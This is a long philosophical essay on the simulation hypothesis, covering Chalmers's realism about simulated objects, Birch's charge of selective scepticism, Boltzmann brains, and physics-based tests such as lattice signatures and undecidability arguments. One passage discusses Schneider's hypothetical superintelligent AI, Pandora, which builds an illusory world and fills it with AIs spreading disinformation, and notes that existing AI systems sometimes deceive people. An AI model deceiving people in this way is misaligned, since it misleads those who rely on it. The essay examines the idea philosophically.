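Terry Horgan objects that a brain in a vat would be wrong about nearly everything, however well the program worked. In Chalmers's account, Horgan thinks experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties. When I see a cup to the left of a plate, I attribute to them a relation that I grasp from experience, and nothing in the computer stands in that relation.

Chalmers agrees that something in such an experience would be false, but thinks it is false already. He distinguishes Color, the simple quality that seems to cover the surface of an apple, from ordinary color. Science has shown that apples don't have Color, but they are still red because they have whatever property normally causes us to see red. Likewise, we seem to live in a Space that is Euclidean, absolute and fundamental, and relativity gives us good reason to think that we don't. Even so, it is still true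 that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. A simulated world would also lack Color and Space, but it could still have ordinary color and space.

Horgan accepts this treatment of color but not of space. He also thinks digital properties are the wrong sort of thing for our spatial words to refer to, partly because nobody in a simulation perceives genuine objects. Chalmers replies that they do perceive genuine objects, which are digital. His point about relativity is good, but it doesn't settle the matter. Relativity changed our view of distance without abolishing it, whereas two files that represent neighbouring cups may be stored at opposite ends of a computer, or in no fixed place. Chalmers also needs to claim that distance is whatever plays the role of distance, which Horgan denies.

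Peacocke attacks that claim with a thought experiment. He imagines a flat world of sounds, in which a sound affects only other sounds of similar pitch and can move gradually from one pitch to another. Chalmers says that space is partly what governs motion and interaction in this way. Pitch does so here, but Peacocke says that it is obviously not a third dimension of space. In reply, Chalmers asks us to suppose that this is *our* world, and that what we have always experienced as height is pitch. He thinks we would say that we had discovered what height is, which seems right. He admits that the case is less clear if pitch plays no part in how we perceive space. So experience has to help pick out what counts as space. Peacocke objects that this is circular, because we identify spatial experiences by their connection with space. Chalmers replies that we can recognise an experience as spatial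 without first knowing what space is.

### Simulated people

The argument about photons doesn't extend to other people's minds. If something does everything a train does, it is a train, but a thing might do everything a happy person does and feel nothing. Chalmers accepts this because he doesn't think that consciousness is just a causal role. (Daniel Stoljar has argued that this view of the mind conflicts with Chalmers's structural view of matter, which Chalmers, in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, denies.)

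Helton, in *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life*, argues that the simulation hypothesis makes the problem of other minds worse. Whoever simulated us might have had qualms about creating eight billion conscious people, many of whom would suffer terribly, or might have wanted to save computing power. They could therefore have made only a few people conscious and filled the rest of the world with mindless automata. She thinks that if God told us we know nothing about atoms and shrubs, many of us would be curious once the shock wore off, but that we would be horrified to hear that we don't know whether our friends and families are sentient.

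Chalmers agrees that this would be very bad, though he thinks the bad part would be that nobody else had a mind, not that I didn't know whether they did. But he argues that simulations with only one conscious person are less of a threat than their number suggests. If there were a million of them and one simulation with a billion conscious people, a conscious sim would be a thousand times more likely to be in the crowded simulation. The result depends on those figures. If conscious minds account for almost all the cost of a simulation, the money for one crowded simulation would pay for nearly a billion single-person ones, and a conscious sim would be about equally likely to be in either kind.

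### From false worlds to faulty reasoning

None of these scenarios interferes with my reasoning. Two trees and three more make five even if the trees are made of bits. As Grau recounts in *Philosophy and the Matrix*, Descartes thought he could trust arithmetic even if he was dreaming, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. But Descartes then asked how he could know that an all-powerful God had not made him go wrong every time he added two and three. This doubt is about his origin as well as his surroundings, and it could apply to an artificial mind even if its world were real.

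Chalmers's account of simulated objects does not address the worry that a simulation's maker could tamper with our reasoning. A maker can make "there is a table" true by supplying something that does what tables do, but nobody can make two and three equal six. Chalmers calls such tampering "mind control" and treats it as a separate problem from simulation, because someone could also tamper with an ordinary brain in an unsimulated world. He grants that code may be easier to manipulate than brains, and that doubt about one's own reasoning is especially hard to defeat.

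Schneider's *Illusory world skepticism* gives Descartes's deceiver a modern form. A superintelligent AI called Pandora builds a simulated world as unlike its own as possible, with invented laws, a fake history and a made-up religion, and fills it with AIs that spread disinformation. Schneider accepts that the objects in this world are real, but says its inhabitants are still victims of an illusion. She does not think the Pandora scenario is likely, but she suspects that if we are in a simulation, a superintelligent AI built it, since the most advanced civilisations would probably be much older than ours and no longer biological. Existing AI systems sometimes deceive people, so a more powerful one might too. She says the probability of an illusory world may be below 10%, but that we can't dismiss it as fiction.

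Chalmers replies that a maker who intends to deceive people may not succeed. If the machines in *The Matrix* think they have tricked humans into believing in tables, the machines have made a philosophical mistake. The laws Pandora sets are the real laws of her victims' world, however much they differ from the laws of her own. A fake history is more serious, because it would make people's beliefs about the past false. But Chalmers's point about the video call applies here too. To produce convincing records and memories of a long past, Pandora might have to simulate much of it, and then much of it would have happened.

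Schneider also considers why anyone would simulate a universe with quantum physics when a simpler one would do, and suggests that the strange laws might be there to fool us. This makes the hypothesis too flexible, since a deceiver could also have chosen simple laws to fool us. She mentions Descartes's deepest worry, that the demon might deceive us about our own reasoning, but her argument doesn't extend to it. Pandora deceives people only about their world, and they could in principle reason their way to suspecting that she exists.

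### Designed minds and evolved minds

Descartes argued that if he owed his existence to chance or a chain of causes rather than to God, then the less powerful his origin was, the more likely he was to be so imperfect that he was always wrong. By this argument, a mind that evolved has more reason to distrust its own reasoning than one that someone designed, although the opposite may seem true.

The *Online Appendices for Reality+* discuss a similar argument about perception by the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman. Evolution favors creatures that leave offspring, whether or not they see the world correctly, and Hoffman argues that useful ways of seeing the world falsely far outnumber useful ways of seeing it correctly. Chalmers answers that if red is whatever normally causes reddish experiences, then creatures with differently wired eyes can all be right about what is red. He adds that the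 argument fails completely for numbers. If a creature saw two balls as three and three balls as two, taking one ball away from what looked like two would leave what looked like three.

An evolved mind has some reason to trust its counting, because ancestors who counted badly would tend to have left fewer children. It has less reason to trust its opinions about whether a computer produces the universe, since being wrong about that would not have affected how many children its ancestors left. A designed mind may have at least as much reason to trust its counting, because engineers who want a robot to run a power station also need it to count correctly.

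But designers can target a single belief. If they wanted a robot to think it was human, they could make every argument that it is artificial seem absurd to it and leave the rest of its reasoning alone. There was no comparable selection pressure to hide our origin from us. Evolved minds still have weaknesses that somebody could exploit. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then present the other face as their choice. People often don't notice, and they explain why they chose a face they had actually rejected.

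Mistakes can also be discovered through their effects on the world. If a robot in a real factory miscounts the bolts on a pump, the pump leaks, no matter who designed the robot. But a maker who also controls the robot's surroundings can stop the leak, or erase the robot's memory of it. An artificial thinker in a simulated world therefore has the most reason to worry about undetected mistakes. A robot that knows only that someone made it should try to learn what its makers wanted before it decides how far to distrust itself, and it can't learn that by reasoning alone.

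### Whether anyone can state the doubt

In its most general form, the doubt starts from the possibility that a maker designed me so that bad reasoning seems good to me. I can't rule this out, so I can't trust any reasoning that seems good to me. But this argument is itself reasoning that seems good to me. If its conclusion is true, the argument gives me no reason to accept it. I could accept it because the argument is sound only by trusting some of my own reasoning.

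The sceptic can answer that she is only borrowing my standards to show that they undermine themselves. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it shows at most that my standards conflict. I could resolve the conflict by giving up the assumption that I must rule out every such maker before I trust myself. Giving up that assumption wouldn't prove that my reasoning is reliable. Descartes tried to prove that his was by arguing that God exists and is no deceiver, but Antoine Arnauld, one of his first critics, pointed out that Descartes had to rely on his reasoning to make the argument. Any other proof would have the same fault. A maker might have tampered with all my reasoning, even though I could never have a good argument for thinking so.

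A narrower doubt does not have this problem. A robot might suspect that its makers had distorted its judgement on one subject, its own origin, because they had a motive. It can reach this suspicion through logic and what it knows about its makers, without relying on the judgement it suspects. Similarly, the psychologists who discovered choice blindness used their own reasoning to find a fault in other people's. The robot can then give less weight to how obvious its origin seems and more to what it can observe. If Cutie had done this, it might have taken more notice when Powell and Donovan assembled another robot in front of it.

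## Whether the simulation argument undermines its own evidence

The guests in the robot hotel know how many of them are robots. A guest who suspects she is one has no reason to doubt that number, because the guest list is accurate whether she is a robot or a human. Bostrom's estimate of how many sims there could be, by contrast, rests on observations of neurons and computers in our own world. If we are in a simulation, those observations may be evidence only about the simulation, not about the world that contains the computer running it. So anyone who concludes that she is a sim seems to lose the evidence that led her to that conclusion.

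### Good evidence about computers, poor evidence about hands

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, turns this worry into three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Good Evidence: scientific evidence supports claims about the physical limits of computing.
2. Impoverished Evidence: my evidence does not support any empirical claim that bears on whether I am a sim, such as the claim that I have two real human hands.
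3. Parity of Evidence: I am at least as well placed to know about my own body as about the limits of computing.

Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation, which he needs to show that civilisations could run huge numbers of simulations. It also assumes that we lack good evidence about our own bodies. He needs this for the indifference principle, because if my hands are evidence that I am not simulated, I have no reason to set my credence by the share of minds like mine that are simulated. He therefore has to hold that I know more about the limits of planet-sized computers than about whether I have hands. Birch calls this selective scepticism and sees no good reason for it.

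Chalmers could reply that simulated hands are hands, so a sim has them too. But this reply doesn't help with claims that a sim would get wrong. Thomas considers the claim that the universe is billions of years old and was mostly lifeless for much of that time. Simulators could save effort by simulating only the inhabited part and making the rest look vast and empty. If I know that the emptiness is real, I have evidence against being in most simulations. Thomas suggests that I may not know it, because sims see the same sky, and the way things look may itself make it likely that I am a sim. He admits that he has no compelling argument for this.

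Another defence is that even a sim can learn something about the computer running its simulation, which must be at least as powerful as any computer it simulates. Birch answers that the simulators need only make powerful computers *seem* possible to an observer. This is a good answer because Bostrom's planet-sized computer exists only as a calculation, so the simulators would not have had to simulate one. According to Birch, a sim can be confident only that some civilisation could run at least one simulation, and for all the sim knows, simulating one person took a computer the size of a galaxy.

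Birch accepts selective scepticism in one kind of case, which he takes from Elga. Suppose I learn that a brain in a vat somewhere in my world has exactly my experiences, and that the embodied person's experiences are accurate. I can then wonder whether I am the brain without doubting anything else I believe about the world, since the brain believes the same things and is right about them too. But if I knew that bananas looked a different colour to the brain, I would have to doubt my beliefs about the colour of bananas. The simulation argument doesn't require sims to share all my experiences, but it does require their observations to be as good a guide to the real limits of computing as those of unsimulated people. Birch sees no reason to think they are, since simulators could show sims any physics they liked.

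People in an ancestor simulation would have some reason to trust their evidence about computers. Their makers copy their own history, physics textbooks included, so if the makers' world had different laws, the simulated people would read different textbooks. Their beliefs about computers would therefore be right, and not by luck. Bostrom says he concentrated on ancestor simulations because the method is more solid there, and that it is unclear how anyone could estimate the probability that our simulators' world resembles ours. The argument is therefore strongest for ancestor simulations, but nobody knows what share of simulated people live in them.

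### What the reply by cases saves

Bostrom answers the objection that his argument undermines its own evidence by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, the outer world permits simulations, and his third alternative is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is accurate and his original reasoning applies. Either way, at least one of his three alternatives is true.

In the first case, whether the third alternative follows depends on its wording. If it is only that we are in a simulation, it follows trivially. But in the 2003 paper, it is that nearly everyone with our kind of experiences is a sim, which does not follow from my being one, as the example of the galaxy-sized computer shows. Birch concludes that the reply supports at most the weaker, four-part claim that either I am a sim or one of the original three alternatives is true.

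The reply does not support a high credence in being simulated. Its second case assumes we are not in a simulation, so the probability of that case cannot count toward our being simulated. Someone can accept both halves of the reply whether their credence in being simulated is 1% or 60%. Bostrom draws only the disjunction from the reply, and he still needs some form of indifference principle to get a credence.

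Birch argues that indifference fails here, using a variation on Bostrom's example of an undetectable DNA sequence. Suppose that only people without the sequence get reliable information about how common it is, and you hear that 60% of people carry it. Birch denies that your credence that you carry it must be at least 60%. If you have no reason to think that you lack the sequence, you have no reason to believe the figure. If you do have such a reason, you have other evidence and should not rely on the percentage.

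A numerical example supports him. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, and carriers hear one of these at random. You then have a 20% chance of being a non-carrier who hears "60%" and a 20% chance of being a carrier who hears it, so if you hear "60%", your credence that you are a carrier should be 50%. If carriers always hear "60%", it should be 67%. The answer depends on what carriers hear, just as the strength of the simulation argument depends on what simulators show their sims.

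Chalmers gives a bolder reply in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. He argues that we are probably in a simulation whether or not our evidence about computer power is badly misleading. If it is, the most likely reason is that we are in a simulation, and if it is not, the original argument leads to the same conclusion.

Both steps are open to objection. Against the first, scientists have often been badly wrong for reasons unrelated to simulation. For example, we may have greatly underestimated how much computing a conscious mind requires, in which case there may be very few sims. Against the second, Birch points out in an online discussion of his paper that assuming our evidence is accurate makes it much less likely that we are sims, so we can no longer apply indifference as if we had assumed nothing.

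### Boltzmann brains

Physicists have a similar problem. If a gas stays in equilibrium for long enough, its particles will fall by chance into almost any arrangement, including, extremely rarely, a brain with all my present memories. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates that they form at a rate of about one in e to the power of 10⁶⁶, which is so low that the units of time and space hardly matter. But they will still vastly outnumber people who evolved on planets if the universe lasts long enough, as the leading model of cosmology arguably implies it will. Indifference then implies that I am almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

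A fluctuation can produce arms, legs and an office to sit in, so having them doesn't show that I'm not a fluctuation myself. Looking through a telescope twice and finding the sky still there doesn't show it either. Carroll notes that nearly all observers produced by fluctuations who remember looking twice have a false memory.

Schwarz uses this case to show what is wrong with the simulation argument. Let "Physics" be what we take ourselves to know about the physical world, and "Boltzmann" the hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain. Bayes' rule gives:

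P(Physics) = P(Physics | Boltzmann) × P(Boltzmann) / P(Boltzmann | Physics)

Since P(Boltzmann) can't be more than 1, it follows that:

P(Physics) ≤ P(Physics | Boltzmann) / P(Boltzmann | Physics)

Physics includes the claim that we live on a planet about 150 million kilometres from a star. This is false if I am a Boltzmann brain, so Schwarz sets P(Physics | Boltzmann) at zero, which makes P(Physics) zero as well. Even if we allow 0.001 instead, and indifference makes P(Boltzmann | Physics) 0.9, P(Physics) is at most about 0.001, so I would have to be about 99.9% sure that our physics is wrong.

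One must therefore give up either the physics or indifference, and Schwarz gives up indifference. He already thinks that sceptical scenarios deserve very little credence before any evidence, and he applies this even when the deceived and the undeceived live in the same world. On his view, I can be confident that I am not a Boltzmann brain even if a trillion of them have my experiences.

Carroll rejects any cosmology in which Boltzmann brains dominate. He calls such theories cognitively unstable, meaning that if one is true, nobody can be justified in believing it. If I am a fluctuation, my knowledge of physics got into my head by chance, so I have no reason to trust my calculation that I am probably a fluctuation. He accepts that we might live in such a universe and that no evidence could make this noticeably less likely, but he recommends giving these theories a prior of zero, or close to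 it, partly on pragmatic grounds. He also considers something like Schwarz's option, which is to assume in advance that I am an ordinary observer, but thinks this "seems like cheating" because observers in my position can't check it.

Schwarz's choice looks better here. How long the universe will last depends on matter and energy, and it would be strange if we could work it out from which answers are awkward to believe. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, is also uneasy about adding a special principle and argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule out these theories.

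Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, deny that the argument for Boltzmann brains forces a choice. Laws of physics relate what happens at different times, so we can only learn them by trusting records of the past. If the records are reliable, I am not a Boltzmann brain, and if they aren't, I have no reason to believe the laws that predict Boltzmann brains. They compare the argument to convicting a man on one security video while hiding a second that clears him. Their objection closely resembles Birch's, and they too don't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is false. Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, similarly argues that the evidence that seems to favour theories predicting Boltzmann brains does not support them.

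The dispute is still open. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate it, one as a realist and the other as an idealist. The idealist holds that I am a pattern of information with no location in any world, and that my next experience is probably whatever an ideal method of induction would predict from that pattern, however many Boltzmann brains share it. On this view there is no fact about which copy I am, so I have no possibilities to be indifferent between. This avoids the problem but has a major drawback, since it makes the physical world a by-product of such patterns.

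### How far the parallel goes

Unlike a Boltzmann brain's beliefs, a sim's beliefs may have some connection with its surroundings. The same inequality shows how much that connection matters. For the simulation rows in the table below, "our science" means that our beliefs about brains and computers are true of the outer world, and that most people like me are sims. For the robot, it means our beliefs about the world and the number of robots in it. The figures are illustrative.

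| What I might be | Chance that our science is right if I am one | Chance that I am one if our science is right | Highest possible credence in our science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Boltzmann brain | 0.001 | 0.9 | about 0.1% |
| A sim, if outer worlds are usually unlike ours | 0.05 | 0.9 | about 6% |
| A sim, if outer worlds are usually like ours | 0.6 | 0.9 | about 67% |
| A robot in an unsimulated world | nearly 1 | 0.9 | no limit |

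The last row shows why the robot hotel doesn't raise this problem. If someone counts the robots around her and concludes that she is probably a robot too, the robots she counted are still real. An argument that I am artificial need not undermine its own evidence unless it also casts doubt on my world or my memory.

The charge that the simulation argument undermines its own evidence is serious for sims only if their makers usually invent the physics of the simulated world. Low confidence in our science would remove Bostrom's reason for thinking that I am a sim, but it would not show that I am unsimulated, since I could still be a sim in an outer world that is nothing like ours.

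Schwarz concedes that if Chalmers is right that simulated trees are trees, a sim's methods for finding out what exists are fairly reliable, and the simulation argument might need no other methods. Schwarz may be conceding too much, because a sim can be right about its own computers and still be wrong about the machine that runs its world.

### Two ways to run the argument

Discussions of the simulation argument often fail to separate two lines of reasoning. In one, we assume that our ordinary picture of the world is right and argue that we can't tell where in it we are. This works for Dr Evil, whose duplicates have exactly his experiences, but not for most sims. Suppose historians will one day simulate our century nine times, and no record of the crack in my kitchen ceiling will survive. On this picture, every sim sees a ceiling different from mine, so I can tell from the crack that I am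 not one of them. Schwarz gives a similar example in which our evidence implies that there will be sims in the future but that there are none now. It would be odd to infer that I am probably one of them, since I know I am not in the future.

Looking up at the ceiling seems too easy a way to escape the simulation argument, since a sim under a different ceiling could reason in the same way and be wrong. The other line of reasoning avoids this problem by comparing complete descriptions of the world before anyone looks. In one description, the cracked ceiling is in the original century. In each of nine others, it is in a different simulated century. A crack is no more likely in an original ceiling than in a simulated one, so all ten descriptions seem to deserve the same prior. I would see the same crack in all ten, and I am a sim in nine of them, so my credence in being a sim should be 90%.

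This partly answers Birch. I keep the beliefs that all ten pictures share, such as that there is one original century and nine copies, and give up those on which they differ. But the argument now rests on a claim about priors that Schwarz will reject. He has to say that a picture is less probable if *I* am one of the people deceived in it, which is what his rejection of indifference amounts to. He can't object that the simulated pictures have an extra layer of reality, because all ten have the same layers. *Against Self-Location* (2024) takes a position in between. It argues that no physical process placed me in either a real person or a sim, so nothing fixes the odds and I may be confident either way.

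Large numbers also cause problems for the second line of reasoning. Suppose I think the ordinary picture is ten times as probable as each simulated one, but there are 1,000 simulated centuries. The odds are then 100 to 1 that I am a sim, or about 99%. If I also compare worlds of different sizes, I can imagine one with enough sims to outweigh any evidence that simulations are impossible. Anyone who reasons this way must therefore either justify comparing only worlds with the same number of people or give the crowded ones extremely low priors.

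### Thomas's repair

Thomas agrees with the critics that evidence about my own world can't straightforwardly show that most people are simulated. If I am simulated, I have never experienced the unsimulated world, and it need not resemble mine. So he asks what the evidence shows assuming that I am not simulated, in which case I can take it at face value.

In Thomas's example, if I am not simulated, there is a 90% chance that there are no sims like me and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated person, so the expected ratio of sims to unsimulated people is 10 to 1. The possibility that there are no sims gets 9 units of probability, and the possibility that there are sims but I am not one gets 1 unit. By indifference, the possibility that I am a sim gets 100 units. The odds that I am a sim are then 100 to 10, or about 91%. Thomas never relies on evidence that his conclusion would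 undermine.

His result depends on what the 10% refers to. I might instead think there is a 10% chance overall that sims exist, whether or not I am one, and then use the principle of indifference to split that 10% between being a sim and not being one.

| What the 10% means | No sims exist | Sims exist and I am not one | Sims exist and I am one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of sims if I am unsimulated | 8% | 1% | 91% |
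| The chance of sims overall | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |

Thomas is right that people who forecast the future of computing take for granted that their world is the original one, and this supports the first row. But his method also turns remote possibilities into near certainties. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion sims per person gives odds of a million to one that I am a sim. It seems more reasonable to accept the second row and conclude that, if I am unsimulated, there will probably never be many sims like me. This is easier to believe, although it is also an odd thing to learn without studying computers.

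### What would settle it

Part of the dispute is empirical, because Birch's objection is much weaker if most simulators reproduce their own physics, and close to decisive against Bostrom's argument if most of them invent it. But we could study only the simulators in our own world, and if we are sims, they may be a poor guide to the people who made us. Such evidence would be most useful if treated as Thomas treats it, as showing what happens if we are not simulated.

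Both sides of the dispute about indifference expect the same experiences, so no observation can settle it. We need a principle that gives sensible answers about both Dr Evil and Boltzmann brains, and Birch's condition for selective scepticism suggests one. I should be indifferent about which of several thinkers I am only if their experiences are equally good guides to the facts I used to count them. Dr Evil and his duplicates pass this test, since they all have correct beliefs about the Philosophy Defense Force. Sims in faithful ancestor simulations also pass, but Boltzmann brains and sims in worlds with invented physics fail.

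Schwarz would still object to the cases that pass. He would have to explain why Dr Evil may be confident that he is the original, and accept that in Elga's coin experiment Al can become sure how a coin landed merely by waking up. This is easier to accept for Boltzmann brains, because if a chance fluctuation could have replaced Al, depending on how the coin landed, he would have no reason to trust his memory that anyone tossed it.

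## Whether physics can show that the universe is or is not computed

A proof that no computer could produce a universe like ours would make arguments about priors or indifference unnecessary. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim to have one in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, and call simulation "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". Other physicists have looked for signs of a simulation in experiments, or calculated how much energy one would need.

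### An argument from unprovable truths

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, breaks down at the centres of black holes and at the Big Bang. Many physicists hope for a deeper theory, quantum gravity, that would work there too and explain where space and time come from. Faizal and colleagues assume that a complete theory of this kind would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

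1. The theory must be consistent and able to express arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, it can express some truths that it can't prove.
3. Some of these truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. So no algorithm can deliver all the physical facts.
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so no simulation can reproduce the universe.

To cover the missing facts, they add a "truth predicate", which certifies statements as true without deriving them from the axioms. No program could list everything it certifies. They think nature contains such a predicate, and they cite Lucas and Penrose for the idea that human mathematicians have access to truths beyond any algorithm. Their argument therefore lacks the same premise as Lucas's.

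The third step is also weak. Gödel's theorem supplies an unprovable sentence about whole numbers, and Faizal and colleagues assert, without showing it, that facts about black holes are unprovable too. In support, they cite a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's about complexity, where the complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin showed that a theory can't prove, of any particular string, that its complexity exceeds a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues take this to mean that a theory can't decide any sentence whose own complexity is above a certain level, but arithmetic proves "n = n" for every whole number n, however long and patternless its digits.

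The truth predicate doesn't support Faizal and colleagues' argument. They define it as something no algorithm can capture and then say that it helps produce the universe, which anyone who thinks the universe might be a simulation will deny.

Faizal and colleagues offer some evidence from physics. No algorithm can determine, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. There is also no algorithm that can determine in general whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. They treat such results as signs that the truth predicate operates in the world.

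### The Game of Life

In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment from December 2025, Redden replies that a program can run a world without deciding every statement about it. Redden's example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and all other cells die or stay dead.

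Suppose three live cells form a horizontal row. The two end cells have only one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The cells just above and below it have three each, so they come to life. The row is now vertical. At the next step it becomes horizontal again, and it keeps alternating forever.

Other patterns are much harder to predict. People have built patterns that work as computers, and they can design a pattern that settles down only if a particular program halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt, so none can determine, for every pattern, whether it will settle down. But a computer doesn't need such an algorithm to run the Game of Life. It computes what a pattern looks like after 1,000 steps by applying the rule 1,000 times.

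Here, a question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. A world's physics is uncomputable if no algorithm can work out what happens next, even from a complete description of the present. The Game of Life raises undecidable questions although its physics is computable. Only uncomputable physics would stop an ordinary computer from running a world, and Faizal and colleagues give no good reason to think ours is uncomputable.

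If a big enough Game of Life contained intelligent creatures, they could discover their world's rule, prove Gödel's theorems and repeat the argument of Faizal and colleagues step by step. They would wrongly conclude that no computer was running their world.

The results about quantum matter don't rule out a simulation either. The theorem about energy gaps concerns a problem about idealised, infinitely large systems, which a program doesn't have to solve to simulate a finite lump of metal. Even a valid proof that physics is uncomputable would rule out only simulations that reproduce all of physics. A computer could still feed a brain in a pod an approximation good enough to fool it.

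### What uncomputable physics would show

Redden says that to rule out simulation by an algorithm, one would need evidence of hypercomputation, a physical process that does something no Turing machine can. For example, suppose a crystal glows red when someone enters the code of a program that eventually halts, and blue when the program runs forever. If the crystal were always right, no ordinary program could produce its behaviour.

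Nobody has found such a crystal, and we couldn't test one completely. Even a million correct answers could come from a stored list, and for many programs we wouldn't know which answer was correct. Still, if a crystal kept answering hard questions and its answers proved correct when we checked them later, I would become less confident that an ordinary computer was producing my world.

Finding that our physics is uncomputable might not make me less confident that I was in a simulation. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson supposes for the sake of argument that our physics is uncomputable, and asks why a larger universe with uncomputable physics couldn't simulate it. Even if we didn't call the larger universe's machine a computer, we could still be living inside it.

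Quantum randomness is less of an obstacle. A Turing machine always does the same thing from the same starting point, whereas radioactive atoms seem to decay at random. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) uses the standard remedy of giving the machine an extra tape of random bits to read.

### Universes that simulate universes

Wolpert's main results concern what one universe could compute about another. He starts with two properties a universe might have. A universe obeys the physical Church–Turing thesis if a program could calculate its state at any later time from its current state. It obeys the reverse thesis if it can contain a computer that can run any program.

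He proves from these definitions that a universe that obeys the reverse thesis can simulate any universe that obeys the thesis itself. The proof is that if a universe's future is computable, some program computes it, and a computer that can run any program can run that one. So if our physics is computable, beings in a universe with a powerful enough computer could be simulating us. The theorem doesn't apply if our physics isn't computable.

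Wolpert also proves that a universe with both properties can simulate itself, given a slightly stronger version of the reverse thesis. He avoids an endless regress, in which the computer simulates itself simulating itself and so on, by letting the computer finish after the moment it simulates. For example, it can calculate the state of the whole universe at noon tomorrow, including its own half-finished calculation at that moment, as long as it finishes after noon. Kleene's recursion theorem, which Alexander used to build a machine that knows its own code, guarantees that a suitable starting program exists.

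If we ran such a program, there would be two instances of each of us, and Wolpert thinks it would be meaningless to ask which was the real one. But a self-simulating computer needs memory that it can keep extending. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe would allow this or has either of the two properties.

His theorems give no probabilities. He points out that there are infinitely many computable universes of the kind he describes, so they can't all have the same positive probability. This is a problem for anyone who wants to spread their credence evenly over possible universes, but less of one for Bostrom, who spreads it over people with similar experiences.

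Even if physics is computable, it doesn't follow that something is computing the universe. An astronomer's program can calculate where the Moon will be next year, but that doesn't mean a program moves the Moon. Aaronson thinks that the deepest results about quantum gravity point towards computable physics, and that in some sense the universe "really is a giant Turing machine", but that wouldn't make it a simulation.

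### Looking for a grid

Physicists already simulate tiny pieces of a universe. To study the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. The simulated regions are a few femtometres across (a proton is one to two femtometres wide), and the points are about a tenth of a femtometre apart. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) ask what we would observe if someone had simulated our universe in the same way, using a cubic grid and the simplest method.

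On such a grid, moving along an edge differs from moving along a diagonal. This hardly matters for a low-energy particle, whose wavelength spans many grid points, but a particle with a wavelength close to the spacing would behave differently in different directions. The grid also limits how much energy a particle can have, and a finer grid has a higher limit.

The best place to look is therefore among cosmic rays, which include the most energetic particles anyone has detected. Physicists expect few of them above a certain energy, because faster protons lose energy when they collide with radiation left over from the Big Bang. Beane and colleagues put this cutoff at about 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, while *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, puts it at about 5 × 10¹⁹. From their figure, Beane and colleagues calculate that the grid spacing is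 at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. With the lower cutoff, the maximum spacing would be about ten times larger.

If the grid spacing were close to the limit, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing were much finer, the collisions would remove the most energetic particles before the grid made any difference. Beane and colleagues also looked at precise measurements of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, but these are thousands of times less sensitive to the spacing.

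Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method. He thinks it would be "wildly computationally profligate" to cover the whole observable universe with a uniform grid. Human physicists already use improved grids that remove many of the distortions. Beane and colleagues concede that only the very earliest universe simulations would probably lack these improvements, though the limit on energy would remain even on an improved grid. They also argue that simulators with finite resources can't make the spacing zero, so in principle the people inside might always discover it. This argument applies only if the simulators use a grid, and Bostrom's simulators may not.

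A cubic pattern would be better evidence for a grid than for a computer, since space might have a grid structure without being computed. A background field with a preferred direction could also make some directions special. Suppose 1% of simulations would show us a cubic pattern, and an unsimulated universe would have a 0.1% chance of showing us one. Finding the pattern would then give a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise a 20% credence that we are in a simulation to about 71%. Searching and finding nothing would give a ratio of about 0.99 and lower that credence to 19.9%.

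### Matter that is hard to simulate

Ringel and Kovrizhin's *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (2017) is about quantum Monte Carlo, a method that uses random sampling to work out how a quantum system behaves. Several news outlets reported that year that the two physicists had proved we are not living in a simulation, but they don't claim this in the paper.

Sampling requires probabilities, which can't be negative, but for some systems the method produces negative numbers, a difficulty called the sign problem. One can still sample the positive and negative contributions separately and subtract, but the two totals may nearly cancel. If the positive contributions add up to 1,000,001 and the negative ones to 1,000,000, the answer is 1, and a sampling error of a tenth of a percent in either total is a thousand times larger than the answer. For many quantum systems, the computation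 needed to get an accurate answer this way grows exponentially with the number of particles.

Physicists can sometimes avoid the sign problem by describing the system in another way. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that for certain systems, related to electrons in thin layers under strong magnetic fields, no local change of description removes the problem. Golan (2021), in *Geometric and computational aspects of chiral topological quantum matter*, later showed that the same is true of a broad class of materials.

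Aaronson's post *Because you asked* gives four reasons why the result doesn't rule out a simulation. The result is about one method, and others might work. When he wrote, nobody had proved that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate quantum ones, though most computer scientists believed it. The simulators might be using a quantum computer. Even if they had only an ordinary one, they could spend a trillion years calculating each second of our lives, and we wouldn't notice the delay.

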